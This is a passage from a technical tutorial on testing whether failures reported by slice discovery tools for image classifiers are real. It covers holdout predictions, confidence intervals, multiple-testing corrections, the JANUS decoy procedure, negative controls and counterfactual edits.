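| Judge | CLIP, which checks that the class stays the same | Wang and colleagues, who knew the planted biases | A generous reading of an unexpected answer |

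To use the table for another tool, the tester replaces the second and third columns, preferably before running anything. The entries should name exact models and datasets, because two products with different names may both contain CLIP. The table should also list people and what they knew at the time.

Wherever the two columns overlap, the tester should imagine a specific mistake in the shared component and work out whether the check would still pass. The distractor test, for example, would list CLIP as the namer in both columns. If CLIP tended to confuse lipstick with lip gloss, the test could reveal it, because Wang and colleagues could see the lipstick for themselves. But if CLIP had missed a change in the person's apparent gender, the test would still have passed. The tester then needs another check for that mistake, such as asking people to classify the edited faces.

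## Testing each reported failure on new data

A tester can check whether a reported failure is real without having a list of true failures. If a tool reports "zebras outdoors", the tester can predict, for example, that accuracy is at least 20 percentage points lower on zebras outdoors than on zebras indoors. The tester then collects images that the tool did not search and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. This test works for both natural and planted faults.

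### From a report to a prediction

The check has five steps:

1. Write down the group in words that another person could apply to an unfamiliar image. Also write down the comparison group and the smallest gap in accuracy that will count as a failure.
2. Gather images that the tool did not search. These can come from a holdout set, which the tester keeps out of the search from the start, or from a new collection.
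3. Have people mark which images fit the description, without seeing the classifier's answers.
4. Run the classifier on both groups and calculate the gap, with a range for its uncertainty.
5. Compare the gap with the prediction. If the prediction fails, record the report as unconfirmed.

The last step rules out rescuing a report by rewording it. If accuracy is normal on zebras outdoors but low on zebras in tall grass, "zebras in tall grass" is a new prediction and must be tested on new images. In their paper on *meval*, a set of statistical tools for checking medical classifiers, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. Statisticians call this practice HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known").

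The threshold should depend on how much harm a failure would do. A five-point gap might matter when a classifier is detecting collapsed lungs but not when it is detecting zebras. A large relative difference can also fall below a threshold set in percentage points. If a classifier's error rate is 1% on most images and 9% on one group, it makes mistakes nine times as often on that group, but the eight-point gap would not meet a 20-point threshold.

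The number of images determines how precisely the tester can measure the gap. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of zebras indoors and 70% of zebras outdoors, with $n$ images in each group. The approximate 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true gap in about 95% of repeated tests, is

$$0.20\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{n}+\frac{0.9\times0.1}{n}}$$

| Images in each group | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
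|---|---|
| 15 | −8 to 48 |
| 40 | 3 to 37 |
| 100 | 9 to 31 |
| 400 | 15 to 25 |

With 15 images in each group, an observed gap of 20 points is compatible with no gap. Even with 400, the true gap could be 15 points. A tester who wants to claim a gap of at least 20 points should therefore require the lower end of the interval to reach 20. Requiring only that the observed gap reach 20 would confirm about half of the failures whose true gap is exactly 20.

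### A study of 180 hypotheses

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used this kind of check in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* to test whether slice discovery tools lead people to correct conclusions. They trained a classifier to recognise objects in COCO photographs and planted no faults in it. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and took the top four slices for each object. As a baseline, they made the same number of groups from randomly chosen mistakes.

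Fifteen students with some machine learning experience each saw 12 groups, displayed as grids of 20 images, without knowing which method had produced them. Three students saw each group. For each group they saw, students wrote one hypothesis about where the classifier does badly, which gave 180 hypotheses.

To test a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, following a written labelling guide that they had checked against the images the participant had marked as fitting the description. The labellers did not know which method had produced the group or how often the classifier was wrong on the images. The comparison group was the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli".

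Johnson and colleagues counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower on the matching photographs than on the comparison group. They required at least 15 matching photographs per hypothesis, which left 136 testable hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
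| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

People who saw only random mistakes were still right about a third of the time, so a tester should compare a tool's success rate with that figure rather than zero. Domino clearly beat this baseline. PlaneSpot's lead over the baseline could be due to chance, and so could Domino's lead over PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino on planted faults in COCO, but these results don't support extending that ranking to natural faults.

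Johnson and colleagues found that coherence, the extent to which the images in a slice share a description, was not a reliable sign of a true failure, though many researchers had treated it as one. They measured coherence by how many of the 20 images fitted the participant's description. For the two tools, its correlation was 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct, and neither differed significantly from zero. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from these tools. A coherent set of mistakes can come from a group that the classifier usually gets right, as in the earlier example of zebras with people.

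People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%. A tester should ask several people to describe each slice and test every distinct description, because the tool may have found a real failure even if one person describes it wrongly.

Johnson and colleagues retrieved the test photographs from the same collection that the tools had searched, so a sample could include some of the mistakes that the hypothesis was based on. This could make the gaps look larger than they would on new photographs.

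### Which images, and compared with what

Johnson and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other ways of measuring the gap. In one, they kept the matching photographs but compared them with every photograph of the object. In the other, they also changed the CLIP search to favour photographs that fitted the full description better than they fitted the object's name alone.

| CLIP search | Comparison group | All hypotheses | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random mistakes |
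|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 100 retrieved photographs | 51% | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Description only | Every photograph of the object | 37% | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Description against object name | Every photograph of the object | 68% | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The order of the three methods stayed the same, but the share of correct hypotheses nearly doubled between the second row and the third, partly because CLIP does not retrieve a random sample. The classifier recognised broccoli in 88% of the photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs, probably because CLIP prefers clear, typical views. If the classifier recognised 60% of the photographs matching a hypothesis about broccoli, the gap would be 28 points when measured from the 88% and −2 points when measured from the 58%.

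The safest remedy is to draw both groups at random from the same source and have people label them. If that takes too long, the tester should at least retrieve both groups in the same way, so that any bias toward easy pictures affects both.

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues had a similar problem in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) when they tested Domino on images from outside its search. They took its automatic descriptions of failures for six kinds of object, including bananas and brooms, and retrieved matching images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images. They labelled the first 50 matches for each description. They excluded descriptions that made no sense or left out the object, which were 62% or 33% of the total, depending on how Domino worded them.

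On the remaining descriptions, the stronger of two classifiers failed on 8.6% of images with one style of wording and 7.3% with the other. Gao and colleagues call these rates close to the baseline, but they give two baselines. The classifier failed on 1.3% of web images retrieved with a plain phrase such as "a photo of a banana", and on 11.5% of images from ImageNet, the labelled collection that Domino had searched. The ImageNet figure is less comparable because it also includes cases where the classifier named a different object that was in the picture. The failure rate for Domino's descriptions was about six times the rate for the plain phrase, though only six or seven percentage points higher.

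A description with several conditions allows more than one comparison group. For women under 25, Sutariya and Petersen would use people who are neither female nor under 25 as the comparison group. This needs only one test per group, but a gap could come from sex, age or the combination. A tester who wants to check whether each condition belongs in the description should change one at a time. For "zebras outdoors with people", the tester would also test zebras outdoors without people and zebras indoors with people. If accuracy is just as low on zebras outdoors without people, "with people" does not belong in the description.

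Labelling matches by hand is slow, so some tools use a vision-language model instead. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tool for models that locate objects in images, has a vision-language model judge whether a region fits a hypothesis and converts the answer into a score from 0 to 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that no fixed threshold suits every kind of error, so their tool accepts a hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises. However, it looks for the steepest rise in any short stretch of the ranking, and one of many short stretches may be steep by chance. People should also check a sample of the vision-language model's labels, since two models can make the same errors.

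### Testing many reports at once

Suppose the tester has 40 new images of zebras outdoors, of which the classifier gets 12 wrong, and 40 of zebras indoors, of which it gets 4 wrong. If the setting made no difference, the 16 errors would fall into the two groups at random. A permutation test calculates how often a random division would produce a gap at least this large:

$$p=P\big(|A-8|\ge 4\big)\approx0.048$$

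Here $A$ is the number of the 16 errors that land in a random group of 40 images, which is 8 on average. The result is just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But if a tester checks ten false reports against this threshold and the tests are independent, the chance of confirming at least one could be as high as $1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$.

Sutariya and Petersen use Holm–Bonferroni, one of several standard corrections. It keeps the chance of even one false confirmation below a set level. With ten reports and a level of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The zebra report would not pass unless almost all the others had already passed.

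Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict. It limits the average share of false reports among those the tester confirms. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)}\le\frac{q\,r}{m}$$

and confirms the first $r$ reports. With $m=10$ and a limit $q$ of 10%, the zebra report could pass only as one of at least five confirmed reports.

Testing on new images makes the correction much smaller because it has to account only for the reports being tested, not every group the tool searched. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches for weak groups in one part of a dataset and tests them in another. It compares each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance, then applies Benjamini–Yekutieli, a stricter correction that remains valid when the tests depend on one another. Tests of a diagnosis tool's reports often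 do, since groups such as "zebras outdoors" and "zebras with people" may share many images.

Splitting the data leaves the tool with fewer images to search. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) describes the same trade-off in statistics, where splitting gives valid tests without further assumptions but may reduce the number of discoveries.

### JANUS, step by step

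In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) combine these ideas in a procedure called JANUS. They use it to audit a language model, but it needs only a record of which answers were wrong and a list of yes-or-no properties of the examples. The same arithmetic would apply to an image classifier, with properties such as "outdoors".

The auditor first fixes the list of properties and divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property $g$, JANUS calculates the lift, which is the difference in error rate between the discovery examples that have the property and those that lack it:

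$$\text{lift}(g)=\text{err}(g=1)-\text{err}(g=0)$$

Next, JANUS creates each decoy by picking a property and shuffling its yes and no values among the examples, leaving the errors unchanged. The decoy applies to as many examples as the original property, but any link with the errors is now due to chance. The lifts of many decoys therefore show how large a lift chance can produce.

JANUS then sets a threshold $\tau$. Let $L$ be the number of real properties and $K$ the number of decoys. If $R(\tau)$ real properties and $D(\tau)$ decoys have a lift of at least $\tau$ in either direction, the estimated share of false discoveries is

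$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau)=\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))}$$

Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 12 of 200 decoys pass some threshold. Since 6% of the decoys pass, we would expect about 0.6 of the 10 real properties to pass by chance, which is 10% of the 6 that passed. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimated share is no more than 10%.

Finally, it measures the selected properties again on the holdout set. It confirms a property only if both groups have enough examples and the group that had the higher error rate before still does, by at least ten percentage points.

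Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions they had designed. The language model had to find a code in a set of linked tables, and some questions required more lookups than others. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. The strongest was a long chain of lookups. The model got 65% of the questions with this property wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. Five of the six properties involved long chains, so they amount to one pattern described in several ways. The sixth was that the relevant rows came late in the tables, and questions with this property had a lower error rate.

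They then tried two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, whose true patterns are unknown. JANUS confirmed no patterns on either. To learn how far these results can be trusted, they ran simulations, some with no real pattern and others with one real pattern of known size.

| Audit | Examples | Properties tested | Confirmed | False report by JANUS | False report by Benjamini–Hochberg | Difference needed for 80% power |
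|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed questions | 160 | 10 | 6 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 0 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 0 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 46–47 points |

The false-report columns show how often each method confirmed at least one pattern in simulated audits that had no real pattern. Benjamini–Hochberg, with the same holdout check and a 10% limit, had a lower rate than JANUS in every case. It also confirmed the same six properties in the real audit, so decoys brought no advantage here. JANUS improved with more decoys. On LongBench v2, its false-report rate fell from 8.4% with 100 decoys to 3.7% with 1,000.

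The holdout check provides much of the protection against false reports. Without it, JANUS would have made a false report in 23% of the simulated LongBench v2 audits. In a separate analysis of that benchmark, one property had a difference of 36 points in the discovery set but only 5 in the holdout set. The 36-point difference was probably exaggerated, though another test might still find a small real effect.

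### How large a failure the test can detect

Power is the probability that a test confirms a real effect. The last column of the table shows that these audits would usually miss all but very large differences. For a true difference of 15 points, JANUS confirmed the pattern in at most 10% of simulations. JANUS confirmed no patterns on the two benchmarks, but with such low power, this is weak evidence that the language model has no systematic failures there.

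A tester can estimate how many images a test needs before collecting them. Repantis and colleagues give an approximation for the holdout step:

$$n\gtrsim\frac{z^2}{(\delta-c)^2}\left[\frac{(p_0+\delta)(1-p_0-\delta)}{\pi}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right]$$

In this formula, $n$ is the total number of images, $\delta$ the true gap, $c$ the threshold, $p_0$ the error rate in the comparison group, and $\pi$ the share of images in the suspected group. For 80% power, $z$ is about 0.84. If the comparison group has a 10% error rate, the two groups are equal in size and the threshold is 20 points, the formula gives:

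| True gap | Images needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 24 |
| 25 points | 90 |
| 22 points | 545 |

The tester needs more images when the true gap is closer to the threshold. These figures assume that the tester is checking a single report and that only the observed gap has to pass the threshold. The tester would need more images to correct for several reports or to require the whole confidence interval to lie above 20 points.

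### Two negative controls

A negative control is a test in which the right result is to find nothing. Repantis and colleagues used one to obtain their false-report rates, shuffling the errors among the examples 50,000 times and repeating the audit. A tester can do the same with a slice discovery tool by shuffling the classifier's predictions and their confidence scores together among images of the same class. Each class keeps the same number of errors, but the errors are no longer related to what the images show.

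The tester then runs the tool and tests its reports on holdout images whose predictions were shuffled the same way. Domino and PlaneSpot return slices for any data, so the tester counts only the slices that pass the test. If no report passes in 59 shuffles, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of a false confirmation is below 5%, because $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$.

Shuffling reveals only false reports that arise by chance, so it would not reveal a tool's tendency to report "smiling" for every face classifier. Like simulated predictions, it also doesn't work for UMO. In both cases, the tester needs a model known to lack the reported fault.

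For a planted fault, the tester can use the control model from the planting stage, and for a natural fault, the tester can repair the classifier. Gao and colleagues repaired a classifier using 600 images from 30 groups on which it often failed. Its accuracy on new images from these groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. They also checked that the repair had not just shifted the mistakes to other images. The original classifier often mistook lemons beside tea for consommé, so they measured accuracy on consommé before and after the repair. Across 19 such control groups, accuracy did not fall.

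Gao and colleagues were testing the repair, but a repaired classifier is also a good control for a diagnosis tool. If the tool reports "lemons beside tea" for both the original and the repaired classifier, the report probably reflects the images or the candidate list more than the classifier.

### Testing an attribute named by a counterfactual tool

To check an attribute reported by a counterfactual tool, the tester should change it with a different method, because the tool's own edits may have changed other things too. The tester also needs control edits, made with that different method, that leave the attribute unchanged.

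Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, tested whether bird classifiers relied on the background. The test concentrated on water birds photographed against water, a group chosen before any edited images were scored. Mansouri cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background, either of the same type or of the opposite type. These are the average accuracies over five training runs:

| Images of water birds | Accuracy |
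|---|---|
| Original photographs | 92.0% |
| Pasted onto a different water background | 93.2% |
| Pasted onto a land background | 40.6% |

The second row is the control. Accuracy hardly changed when the background stayed the same type, so cutting and pasting did not cause the 52.6-point drop in the third row. Without this control, unnatural edges around the birds could have explained the drop.

A tester could check UMO's "collar" report in the same way, by pasting collars onto photographs of cats. As a control, the tester would paste a strip of matching fur in the same place. People who do not know the purpose of the test should confirm that every edited animal still looks like a cat.

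Pairs of real photographs avoid editing altogether. The tester could photograph the same cats in the same place with and without a collar. Only pairs in which the classifier's answer changes are informative. Suppose the answer changes for ten cats, and for nine of them the classifier says "dog" only when the collar is on. If the collar had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

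$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{10}{0}+\binom{10}{1}}{2^{10}}\approx0.021$$

Real pairs are impractical for attributes that nobody can add or remove, such as ear shape. The tester can instead compare different animals that are otherwise alike, although an unnoticed difference between them may explain the result.

### Failures that no report mentions

For an ordinary classifier, testing every report is the only way to estimate how many of a tool's reports are false. If seven of ten reports pass, at most three appear to be false, and some of those three may be real failures that the test lacked the statistical power to confirm.

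The same tests don't estimate the discovery rate, which is the share of the classifier's failures that people found. Domino's 73% in the study by Johnson and colleagues is the share of testable hypotheses that were correct. A tool that reported only one obvious failure could score 100%.

Rare failures are especially likely to go undetected. Johnson and colleagues could not test 44 of their 180 hypotheses because they found too few matching photographs, and a tool needs examples of a failure before it can report one. Even if a tool reported ten failures of a chest X-ray classifier and all ten were confirmed on new patients, the classifier could still be missing collapsed lungs in patients without drains.
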